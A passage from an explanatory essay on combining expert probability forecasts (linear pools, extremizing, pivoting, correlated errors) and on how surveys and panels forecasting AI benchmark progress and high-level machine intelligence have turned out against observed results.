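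The two results may be compatible. A distribution that is much too narrow can score only slightly worse than a calibrated one, as the euro-area histograms did, so a quantile average can have the better score and still fail a calibration test. If an AI survey is meant to estimate the chance of an unusually early arrival, calibration in the tails matters more than the score, and Cooke's result is the more relevant warning.

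### Two repairs

Both of the standard repairs start with an average and then transform it.

The first is the beta-transformed linear pool, which Ranjan and Gneiting proposed along with their theorem. If $F_i(y)$ is expert i's probability that the outcome will be y or less, the corrected probability is

$$G(y)=B_{\alpha,\beta}\Bigl(\sum_i w_iF_i(y)\Bigr),$$

where $B_{\alpha,\beta}$ is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves that rise from 0 to 1. When α and β are both 1, the pool stays as it was. Equal values above 1 push probabilities away from one half and so narrow the distribution, while equal values below 1 widen it. Unequal values also move the centre. With arrival dates, an α larger than β tends to make the forecast later.

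For a yes-or-no event, the pooled probability replaces the sum. In the two-clue example, setting α = β = 5 turns 70% into 90%, leaves 50% unchanged and turns 30% into 10%, which is the correction needed.

The beta transformation can also be applied after EMOS. *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2016) applies it to a weighted average of two EMOS distributions and chooses the weights, α and β to minimise the CRPS over the period used to fit EMOS. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) uses it for forecasts of when an event will happen, which have the same form as AI timelines. There too, α, β and the weights have to be estimated from training data.

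The second repair is extremizing, which moves an averaged probability away from one half. The usual version averages the forecasters' log odds, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of odds, and multiplies the result by a factor d:

$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=\frac dn\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

If three forecasters give probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, their log odds are 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39, with a mean of 0.88. This mean converts back to a probability of 0.71. Multiplying the mean log odds by 1.5 before converting gives 1.32, or a probability of 0.79. A larger factor could push the result above all three forecasts, which no weighted average can do.

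One reason given in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) is that probabilities can't go above 1 or below 0, so random errors near the ends of the scale tend to pull an average towards the middle. Suppose two people with evidence for a 95% chance make errors of one unit of log odds in opposite directions and answer 87% and 98%. The mean of their answers is 93%, but averaging the log odds gives 95%. The median of a large group would also avoid this problem.

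The other justification, shown in the example of the two clues, is that people hedge because they know others have evidence they lack, and they can't allow for what the group knows as a whole. This hedging affects the mean, the median and the average log odds. The right factor depends on which average the analyst begins with and how much information the forecasters share.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) criticize the whole two-step procedure. They argue that the first step averages the forecasts under a model that probably doesn't match how people arrive at probabilities, and that the second makes an ad hoc correction for the mismatch. They prefer to model the forecasters' information directly.

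Point forecasts can also need extremizing. Satopää and Ungar (2015) argue that a weighted average of real-valued forecasts doesn't properly combine the forecasters' information, and propose moving the average away from the quantity's long-run mean. If two economists have different reasons to expect unusually high inflation, the best combined forecast may be higher than either of their individual forecasts.

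### How extremizing has done in tests

The best-known evidence comes from geopolitics. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used forecasts of 69 events by more than 1,300 people. They applied the formula above, with a single factor fitted to the data. *Aggregating forecasts*, a review of this literature, reports that the formula had a better Brier score than the mean, the median, a logarithmic pool and the beta-transformed pool. It did so even though the forecasts didn't follow the distribution it assumes.

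The extremizing factor with the best Brier score was somewhere between 1.16 and 3.92. A factor of 1.16 turns an average of 70% into 73%, while a factor of 3.92 turns it into 97%. The 69 outcomes were enough to show that some extremizing helped, but too few to show precisely how much.

Correcting each person's forecasts before combining them may work better still. The best of the simpler versions of a two-parameter correction recalibrated each person's probabilities and then averaged them in log odds. Its Brier score was 26.7% lower than the plain average's, and it did better on 86% of the problems.

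The results from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, are less encouraging. The table gives scores for equal weights and for weights that favour recent forecasts, based on 847 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. Lower is better for both the Brier score and the logarithmic penalty.

| Combination | Brier, equal weights | Brier, recent weighted more | Log penalty, equal weights | Log penalty, recent weighted more |
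|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.138 | 0.122 | 0.438 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 | 0.417 | 0.380 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.370 |
| Geometric mean of odds, factor 2.5 | 0.131 | 0.115 | 0.430 | 0.386 |

Extremizing by a factor of 2.5 hardly changed the Brier score and increased the logarithmic penalty, because that penalty is severe when a confident forecast turns out wrong. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped much more.

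Metaculus forecasters have also become less underconfident, going from 22% before 2020 to 4% afterwards by the site's own measure. A recalibration factor fitted to the early questions would therefore have made many later forecasts too extreme, much as an EMOS correction can fail after the weather model is upgraded.

*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises the related danger of overfitting. Unless past forecasts were already perfectly calibrated, some extremizing factor would have improved them in hindsight, but it may not improve the next ones. The factor can instead be derived from theory, by finding the one that works best against a hypothetical opponent who divides the information among the experts to make the combined forecast as bad as possible. Under certain assumptions about that information, the best factor is about 1.73, the square root of 3. *Principled extremizing*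 found that this factor did well on Metaculus questions.

The newest tests use repeated forecasts from large language models, and their results conflict. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, found that extremizing significantly improved accuracy. Averaging the log odds and extremizing them gave a Brier score of 0.1085, and applying the same kind of correction to the mean probability gave 0.1076. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), multiplying the log odds of the mean forecast by the square root of 3 worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

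Extremizing also made the forecasts less consistent. The chances that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%, and a measure of how far they missed that total rose by 61%. If a model gives 60% and 50% for such a pair, extremizing raises the total from 110% to 117%. Runs of one model differ from a panel of people, so these tests don't settle how to adjust a survey, but they show that a factor that works for one source of forecasts can make forecasts from another worse.

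### Why EMOS widens and extremizing narrows

Postprocessing widened the economists' distributions, while the theorem implies that a pool of calibrated distributions should be narrowed. The two corrections are consistent because they apply to different kinds of ensemble.

Here $D$ is the variance of the experts' central forecasts, and $\tau^2$ is the average squared error of the panel's mean. A distribution centred on that mean should have variance $\tau^2$. The individual experts' squared errors average $\tau^2+D$, because each expert's error is the error of the panel's mean plus the expert's deviation from that mean.

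If the experts give only point forecasts, the ensemble's variance is their disagreement, $D$. When they share most of their errors, $D$ is much smaller than $\tau^2$, so the ensemble is too narrow and EMOS widens it. If the experts give calibrated distributions, each expert's stated variance already matches that expert's squared error, and these variances average $\tau^2+D$. The linear pool adds the disagreement again, so its variance is $\tau^2+2D$, which is too large by $2D$.

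Overconfidence reduces the excess. Suppose that every expert states a variance that is only a fraction k of what it should be. The pool's variance becomes

$$k(\tau^2+D)+D,$$

which is exactly right when

$$k=\frac{\tau^2-D}{\tau^2+D}.$$

The table converts k into the width of an expert's interval, which depends on the square root of the variance.

| Disagreement D as a share of $\tau^2$ | Expert interval width at which the pool is right |
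|---|---|
| 10% | 90% of the correct width |
| 33% | 71% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 80% | 33% |

The pooled forecast needs widening if the experts' intervals are too narrow for the pool to be calibrated, and narrowing if they are too wide. Even slight overconfidence leaves the pool too narrow when experts share most of their errors, but when they disagree a lot, the pool may be too wide even if they are badly overconfident.

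In the euro-area economic survey, averaging the respondents' histograms was not nearly enough to offset their overconfidence. In the American survey, the calendar-weighted histograms needed widening for growth and perhaps a little narrowing for inflation. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) similarly found that the best way of combining probabilities does not always make the average more extreme.

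An analyst can calculate D from an AI survey's answers as soon as they arrive. But $\tau^2$ and k both depend on outcomes, so the analyst can't tell from theory alone whether to widen or narrow the pool.

The choice of recalibration factor matters for the published figures. In Adamczewski's reanalysis, the pooled curve for HLMI gives a 20% chance by 2031 and an 80% chance by 2110. Multiplying the log odds by 1.5, which would suit a curve that is too wide, changes these to 11% and 89%. Dividing by 1.5, which would suit a curve that is too narrow, changes them to 28% and 72%. The 50% year stays at 2047 in both cases because even odds have log odds of zero, so this kind of correction can't fix a forecast that is too early or too late.

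Moving probabilities away from one half can also push them in the wrong direction. The theorem shows that the average is too close to the event's long-run frequency, which was 50% in the example of the two clues but could be anything. If only 5% of comparable milestones had arrived within such a period, a panel's 20% would already be well above the usual rate. Extremizing it away from 5% by the same factor of 1.5 would raise it to 35%, whereas extremizing it away from one half would lower it to 11%. For a machine that can do every task, nobody knows which milestones are comparable, let alone how often they arrive within a given period.

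## What shared information does to a panel's spread

An analyst can calculate from a panel's answers how much the experts disagree, but not how far their average will be from the outcome. The two can be very different, because errors that all the experts share don't make them disagree.

Suppose that each of n experts forecasts a quantity y with a single number $x_i$, and split each expert's error into two parts:

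$$x_i-y=u+v_i.$$

The common error u is the same for every expert on a given question, and varies from question to question with variance T. The individual error $v_i$ has variance S and is unrelated to u and to the other experts' individual errors. Both parts average zero over many questions. The error of the panel's mean is then

$$\bar x-y=u+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar x-y)=T+\frac Sn.$$

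Adding experts shrinks the second term but leaves T as it was. The panel's spread, on the other hand, depends on how far each forecast is from the mean:

$$x_i-\bar x=v_i-\bar v.$$

Here u cancels out, so the variance of the forecasts (with divisor n − 1) is S on average, however large T is. In the previous section's notation, S is roughly D, and T + S/n is τ².

If the forecasters' shared error has variance T = 4 and their individual errors have variance S = 1, the mean of a panel of 50 has an error variance of 4 + 1/50 = 4.02, or a standard deviation of about 2. A normal distribution fitted to the forecasts gives an 80% interval of 1.28 on either side of the mean, but this interval will contain only 48% of outcomes. An 80% confidence interval for the mean itself extends only 0.18 on either side and will contain 7% of outcomes. If T were 0, the 50 forecasts would have the same spread, but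 their mean would be within 0.18 of the outcome 80% of the time.

An analyst needs outcomes to estimate T, by taking the average squared error of the panel's mean over past questions and subtracting S/n. The constant c in EMOS allows for the same error. A few outcomes give only a rough estimate. With ten independent outcomes and normal errors, a 90% confidence interval for the variance of the mean's error runs from about half to two and a half times the estimate.

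Experts who report whole distributions can allow for the common error themselves, and a calibrated expert would state a variance of T + S. But it isn't possible to tell from their answers whether they have allowed enough for it, and the economists in the euro-area survey had not.

### How many independent experts a panel is worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. The number is easy to find when all the experts are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation r between their errors. One expert's error has variance V = T + S, and r = T/V. The variance of the mean's error is

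$$T+\frac Sn=V\,\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}.$$

The mean of m independent experts would have an error variance of V/m. Setting the two equal gives

$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

As n grows, m approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

| Correlation of errors | 10 experts | 50 experts | 2,778 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 2,778 | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 14.5 | 19.9 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10.0 | 10 |
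| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If the correlation r between experts' errors is 0.3, a panel of 50 is worth 3.2 independent experts, and all 2,778 respondents to the 2023 ESPAI are worth 3.3. Adding people whose errors have a different source helps much more than adding similar people. Two groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between them, would together be worth 6.1. In practice some correlation between the groups would remain, because nobody in either group can foresee a war or an unexpected discovery.

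The 0.3 is an assumption, but Gneiting and Thorarinsdottir's figures for American inflation allow a rough estimate of r for one panel of economists. In the forecast for early 2008, the economists' standard deviation was 0.82 points, so S was about 0.7. Their average error one quarter ahead was 1.44 points, which corresponds to a variance of about 3.3 if errors are normal. If that quarter's disagreement was typical, r is about 0.8, and the 30 economists were worth little more than one.

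The same calculation is impossible for HLMI, because there are no errors to compare yet. AI researchers disagree far more about when HLMI will arrive than economists do about next quarter's inflation, so S is large. But r is low only if T is small compared with S, and nobody knows how large T is.

### Where AI experts' common errors could come from

The clearest evidence of a common error in an AI survey comes from the survey's own questions. In 2023, respondents were randomly assigned one of two forms of the HLMI question, and the two groups' dates for a 50% chance were 17 years apart. At least one group's answer must be 8.5 years or more away from whatever date the evidence supports. More respondents would not have reduced that error, because everyone who answered the same form was exposed to the same influence. A randomised comparison can therefore reveal part of T before any outcome is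 known, but only the part that differs between the groups.

Another plausible source is the research literature. ESPAI's respondents publish in the same few venues and presumably read much of the same work. AI Impacts added four venues in 2023, but this hardly changed the HLMI date, so the new respondents seem to have much the same outlook. This doesn't show that the outlook is wrong, and two groups with no common error would also agree closely.

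Benchmarks and new models are a third possibility. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Individual errors largely average out over hundreds of answers, so the shift probably reflects news that reached most respondents. If the benchmark results in that news overstated what the models could do in real work, forecasts would have become too early across the whole panel. But people can draw different conclusions from the same news, as some LEAP participants did when they moved their forecasts of AI's impact in opposite directions over the same nine months.

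Published forecasts may also pull experts towards one another, since anyone answering ESPAI can look up the dates from earlier rounds. The best evidence that this can harm a panel comes from forecasts of company earnings. *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds* (2020) describes experiments that restricted the information available for randomly selected users and stocks on Estimize, a website that collects earnings forecasts. Independent forecasts produced a more accurate consensus, and Estimize switched to a "blind" format in November 2015. A mistaken consensus could last longer among AI forecasters, who get little feedback on their long-range forecasts, than among earnings forecasters, who see results every quarter.

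### Why overlap determines how far to extremize

Shared information also affects how far to extremize an average probability, meaning move it towards 0 or 1. Suppose two experts both start at 50% and each moves to 70% after seeing some evidence. Each expert's evidence has multiplied the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. If the experts saw separate pieces of evidence that are independent given the outcome, the combined odds are 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.4, a probability of 84%. If both saw the same evidence, the combined probability is still 70%. Extremizing is right only in the first case, but the experts report 70% in both, so their forecasts alone don't show whether to do it.

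Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give a similar example with a coin that is either fair or two-headed. They also prove that knowing the evidence is independent may not be enough to determine the combined forecast. In the previous section's example of two clues, the event happened 90% of the time when both forecasters said 70%. Suppose instead that it happens 100% of the time when both clues are favourable, 40% when one is, and 20% when neither is. The clues are still independent, and each forecaster should still say 70% or 30%. Rates of 80%, 60% and 0% would also produce the same forecasts. Two forecasts of 70% can therefore justify a combined forecast anywhere from 80% to 100%, depending on how the clues combine.

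#### The partial information model

To get a definite answer, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar make assumptions about how information is spread over the panel. They model all the information that bears on an event as a pool of small positive and negative pieces, and the event happens if their total is positive. Each forecaster sees a share δ of the pool and gives the correct probability given that share. Any two forecasters have a proportion λ of their information in common.

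With normally distributed pieces, the best combined forecast has a simple form. It converts each probability into a probit, which is the number of standard deviations at which a standard normal distribution reaches that probability. It then averages the probits and multiplies the average by

$$\alpha=\frac{g\sqrt{1-\delta}}{\sqrt{1-g\delta}},\qquad g=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\lambda},$$

where N is the number of forecasters. The formula for g is the same as the one for the effective number of experts, with the overlap λ in place of the correlation r. If everyone has the same information, g and α are both 1 and the average needs no extremizing.

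The table gives the best combined forecast when two people both say 70%:

| Information in common | Each sees 20% of the pool | Each sees 40% of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 97% |
| Half | 77% | 79% |
| 80% | 72% | 73% |
| All | 70% | 70% |

When the overlap is large, it hardly matters how much each person knows. When there is none, both quantities matter a great deal.

The model can estimate δ and λ from the forecasts of a single event, because well-informed people should give probabilities far from 50% and people with the same information should give similar ones. Satopää and colleagues tested the model on 123 geopolitical events, using the forecasts of 44 superforecasters. The plain average had a Brier score of 0.132, the average of the probits scored 0.128, and the model scored 0.123. The improvement required no past outcomes, but it was small, and they intended the test as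 an illustration.

The model assumes that all disagreement comes from differences in information, which is doubtful for an AI survey. People who were asked different forms of the ESPAI question gave very different answers, though they presumably had much the same information. A model that treated those differences as private evidence would extremize too much. Even in geopolitical forecasting, the forecasts of superforecaster teams often needed little or no extremizing, which Satopää and colleagues attribute to how much information the team members shared.

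### Separating bias, information and noise

A later model allows for mistakes as well as missing information. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the model's three components with a forecaster who must give the chance that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. With no information, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who sees the first toss should say 50% if it lands heads and 0% if it lands tails, and this variation reflects information. One who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36% before seeing either toss, which is bias. One who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first toss will also say 50% or 0%, but this variation is noise because it is unrelated to the result.

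In the general model, an event happens if a hidden quantity Z* is positive, and a forecaster's reading of the evidence is Z. The components are

$$\text{bias}=E[Z]-E[Z^*],\quad \text{information}=\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Z^*),\quad \text{noise}=\mathrm{Var}(Z)-\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Z^*).$$

Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts from a 2011–2015 geopolitical forecasting tournament, all made 30 days before each question closed. They estimated that removing all noise would cut an ordinary forecaster's Brier score by about 50%, while removing bias or supplying the missing information would each cut it by about 25%.

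Several people can be misled by the same irrelevant signal, so noise is not limited to the individual error $v_i$. Experts' forecasts can be correlated because they share information or misconceptions. Averaging removes only the noise that differs between people.

Satopää and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated panel with settings based on the tournament, and these settings give a rough value of r for its forecasters. Z* had a variance of 1, each forecaster had information of 0.20 and noise of 1.00, and any two forecasters' readings had a covariance of only 0.05. A forecaster's error, the reading minus Z*, then has a variance of 1.8, and two forecasters' errors have a covariance of 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.65. That makes r about 0.36, so 75 such forecasters are equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones. Their errors are correlated even though their readings are almost uncorrelated,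 because they all lack most of the same information.

#### What averaging removes

A follow-up, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022), applied the model to ways of combining forecasts. Averaging the probabilities of untrained forecasters improved the Brier score by 0.07 by reducing noise, but 0.02 of this gain was lost because the average was too close to 50% and discarded some private information. Increasing the number of forecasters from 5 to 75 improved the score only a little more.

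The results for different horizons are more relevant to AI timelines. Satopää and colleagues also tested a method that extremizes according to an estimate of how much private information the panel has. For untrained forecasters, about half of the method's improvement came from lower noise. Shortly before a question closed, the rest came more from combining different people's information than from correcting bias. Near the longest horizon they studied, 60 days, correcting bias contributed more, because forecasters were unlikely to have private information that early.

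That bias correction may not carry over to AI. In the tournament's questions, "yes" meant a change from the status quo, which happened about a fifth of the time. The forecasters gave change too high a probability, so moving their forecasts away from 50% usually moved them towards the true rate. Nobody knows the corresponding rate for AI milestones decades away. If forecasters have little private information about events 60 days away, experts may have even less about events 20 years away. In that case, there is little reason to extremize AI timelines on the ground that each expert holds different evidence.

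### Asking experts to predict one another's answers

Researchers can try to measure this overlap in information by adding a question to the survey. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information is Shared*, ask each respondent for an estimate and for a guess at the average of everyone else's estimates. They then correct the average estimate using the gap between it and the average guess, a method they call pivoting.

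Suppose that the shared evidence points to a value s and that all the experts' private evidence, taken together, points to θ. Each expert gives weight w to private evidence and 1 − w to shared evidence. In a large panel, the differences in private evidence average out, but the shared evidence enters every answer. The average estimate is therefore

$$\bar f=s+w(\theta-s),$$

which is too close to s. To guess what the others will say, an expert has to guess what their private evidence is, and the best available guess is the expert's own estimate. This applies the weight w a second time, so the average guess is even closer to s:

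$$\bar g=s+w^2(\theta-s).$$

A little algebra then gives

$$\theta=\bar f+\frac{\bar f-\bar g}{w}.$$

For example, if the shared evidence points to 20 years, the private evidence points to 30, and w, the weight on private evidence, is 0.4, then the average estimate is 24 years and the average guess about others' estimates is 21.6. Dividing the 2.4-year gap between them by 0.4 gives 6, and adding that to 24 gives 30.

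An analyst doesn't know w. Palley and Soll's "minimal pivot" assumes that w is 1 and adds the gap once, which gives 26.4 years. In *Neutral Pivoting*, Rilling (2024) adds it twice, which gives 28.8 years, and proves that, under this model and with a large panel, adding any amount up to twice the gap never gives a larger expected squared error than the plain average, even if some panelists have no private evidence.

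Rilling compared the methods on twelve sets of data, including Palley and Soll's. The table gives the typical error (the root mean squared error) for most of them, each in its own units:

| Task | Plain average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased coins, everyone has a private sample | 7.53 | 5.34 | 5.29 |
| Biased coins, some have a private sample | 12.77 | 10.74 | 9.36 |
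| Biased coins, some share one extra sample | 9.30 | 8.53 | 8.54 |
| Grocery prices | 8.90 | 8.32 | 7.79 |
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 382 |
| Trivia, easiest of five levels | 0.319 | 0.274 | 0.238 |
| Trivia, hardest of five levels | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.422 |
| Basketball, round of 64 | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| Basketball, round of 16 | 0.436 | 0.429 | 0.423 |

The neutral pivot lowered the error by 30% for the first set of coins, but by only 1% and 3% for the basketball games, the only real events that people had to forecast. This is probably because much of the error in forecasting a game comes from luck, which no one's evidence covers. In this respect, forecasting AI timelines is more like forecasting basketball games than estimating the price of groceries.

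The best multiple of the gap also varied, and in hindsight it was above 2 in nine of the twelve data sets and above 5 in six. A multiple of 2 is therefore a cautious choice, but choosing a better one would again require knowing the outcomes.

Pivoting and extremizing tend to help at different probabilities. In their coin experiments, Palley and Soll found that the minimal pivot helped most when the coin's true chance of heads was near 50%, and less when it was near 0 or 100%, where extremizing helps most. They think participants already believed that coins are fair, which pulled both their own estimates and their guesses about others' estimates towards 50%.

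#### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use a similar idea for questions with a fixed set of answers. They ask people to vote and to predict how others will vote, then choose the answer that gets more votes than predicted.

One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, apparently because it is the state's best-known city. The minority who knew the capital is Harrisburg said no but expected to be outvoted. Suppose that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital and 90% if it were. People who are unsure which is true will predict a share between 60% and 90%. The actual share is 60%, so fewer people say yes than predicted, and "no", the correct answer, is surprisingly popular.

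Across 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge. On the 290 questions where Prelec and colleagues also asked people how confident they were, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote.

The surprisingly popular method can also find the right answer when nearly all the votes are biased toward the wrong one. When art professionals judged whether works were worth more than $30,000, each knew that most works aren't, so a majority vote counted this shared knowledge once for every voter. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of judging correctly, but the majority was right only 10% of the time. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a "high" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

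An AI survey would probably more closely resemble the experiment in which dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were cancerous. The method did best there too, but not by a statistically significant margin. According to Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, the likely reason is that all the participants were experts, so their knowledge varied less. The method needs a minority who know something the others don't and are aware that the others don't know it. A panel of AI researchers may have no such minority on the question of when machines will be able to do every task.

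### What an AI survey would have to ask

Pivoting would require one more answer for each ESPAI forecast. After giving the chance of HLMI within 20 years, for example, respondents would estimate the average of the other respondents' answers. Probabilities suit this better than years, because a few answers of "never" would make an average of years meaningless. For the surprisingly popular method, respondents would answer whether HLMI is more likely than not within 20 years and estimate what share of respondents will say yes. Prelec and colleagues recommend adding "Given current evidence" to such questions, because the method can find only the answer that the panel's evidence supports.

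In 2023, the average chance of HLMI within 20 years was 34.7% in the fixed-years form. If respondents had guessed, on average, that the others' mean forecast was 30%, the minimal pivot would have raised the forecast to 39% and the neutral pivot to 44%. Extremizing away from 50% by a factor of 1.5 would have lowered it to 28%. Pivoting and extremizing can therefore move the same forecast in opposite directions.

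LEAP already asks its panelists to predict how the panel will vote in 2030 on AI progress. Those predictions can't replace the extra question, because pivoting needs predictions of what the other respondents are saying now, not what people will think after several more years of evidence.

Respondents who have seen the last round's published result may repeat it as their guess about what the others will say. The gap between their own forecasts and those guesses would then measure how far opinion has moved since that round, and pivoting would extend the recent trend whether or not anyone had private evidence for it. AI Impacts could check for this by asking respondents whether they had seen earlier results.

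Neither method estimates T, even when experts answer honestly and carefully. If every expert misreads a benchmark in the same way, their forecasts and their guesses about one another will both reflect that error. The gap may then be zero, and pivoting would not change the forecast.

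## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

The size of the error a panel shares can be measured only against outcomes, and some outcomes are now known for AI. None of them settles a forecast of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Most are for forecasts made a few months or years ahead about benchmark scores, particular tasks, company revenues or public opinion.

A correction must distinguish errors in a forecast's centre from errors in its width. The EMOS coefficients a and b adjust the centre, and c and d adjust the width.

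### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a set of problems for testing AI systems. Forecasts of the best benchmark score by a given date are easy to check and have usually been too low.

In mid-2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from superforecasters on the forecasting platform Hypermind. They predicted the best scores AI would reach by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the best score in 2021 was 44%. The forecasters expected 57% a year later, but it reached 68%. On MATH, a set of contest problems, their median forecast for 2025 was 52%, but a model had already scored 50.3% by the 2022 deadline. *AI forecasting two years in* places the 2022 results in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions.

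A result in the far upper tail can mean that the forecast was centred too low, that it was too narrow, or both. Hypermind's software may have helped make the forecasts too narrow. One participant, commenting on *AI forecasting one year in*, said the software limited how wide a distribution people could enter. The participant gave a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have put the MMLU result inside their 90% interval, but thought the MATH result would very likely have been above their 95th percentile anyway.

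Other forecasters did better on the same benchmarks. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Steinhardt's predictions and the crowd forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, while superforecasters still expected too little progress.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, so its participants could have learned from that year's surprises. They underestimated progress again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the results that occurred:

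| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The olympiad result came in July 2025, giving the experts' forecast a Brier penalty of 0.84 and the superforecasters' forecast a penalty of 0.95. A forecast of 50% would have received 0.25.

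#### One-year forecasts for 2025

A later group of forecasters predicted benchmark results much more accurately. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of that year from 421 people, mostly readers of its newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results, describes the forecasters as fairly junior. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, a far earlier date than respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) gave.

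| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts were almost exact for two benchmarks, too high for one and too low for two. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Some forecasters had expected AI companies to be reluctant to publish high scores on such a test.

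The median FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly because two errors offset each other. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made in the weeks after was about 10% above it.

The way these questions were settled is also a reason not to read much into errors of only a few points. The 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, but the survey's organisers used Epoch AI's tests for the final figure, and Epoch AI had scored o3 at only 18.7%. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after that date are not strictly comparable. The RE-Bench result covers five of the benchmark's seven tasks. None of this could explain a 20-point miss on Cybench.

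#### Recent benchmark forecasts from LEAP

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) also forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Because the question is about the best score, the 2026 result must be at least 33%, even if later problem sets are harder.

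The miss is large, but the test was too small to measure ability precisely. A reader commenting on the Institute's report noted that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five of them. When the survey opened, each of the four leading models had solved one. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would get five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain one model's score, but it becomes a likelier explanation when many models take the test and only the best result counts. This kind of noise pushes record scores up, so forecasters who overlook it will guess too low.

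METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes at a given success rate. In spring 2026, LEAP's panelists also forecast the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Within 18 days of the survey opening, the longest horizon had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of December.

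METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, gives horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure can't settle LEAP's question, because it is for 50% success on a new set of harder tasks. If the 80% horizon had grown at the estimated rate from 8 May, it would have passed eight hours in early October 2026. The median expert gave even odds that it would pass eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028.

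### Milestones from the 2016 survey

The first ESPAI was run in 2016, so many of its shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, Levermore (2023) scored the forecasts for 32 of its narrow tasks. AI Impacts had defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it in less than a year. To allow for the year a lab might need, Levermore compared public achievements by February 2023 with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey.

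By Levermore's count, AI had reached ten of the milestones, and the experts' median forecasts implied about nine. The Brier score was 0.21. The table groups Levermore's verdicts by the probability that the experts had given:

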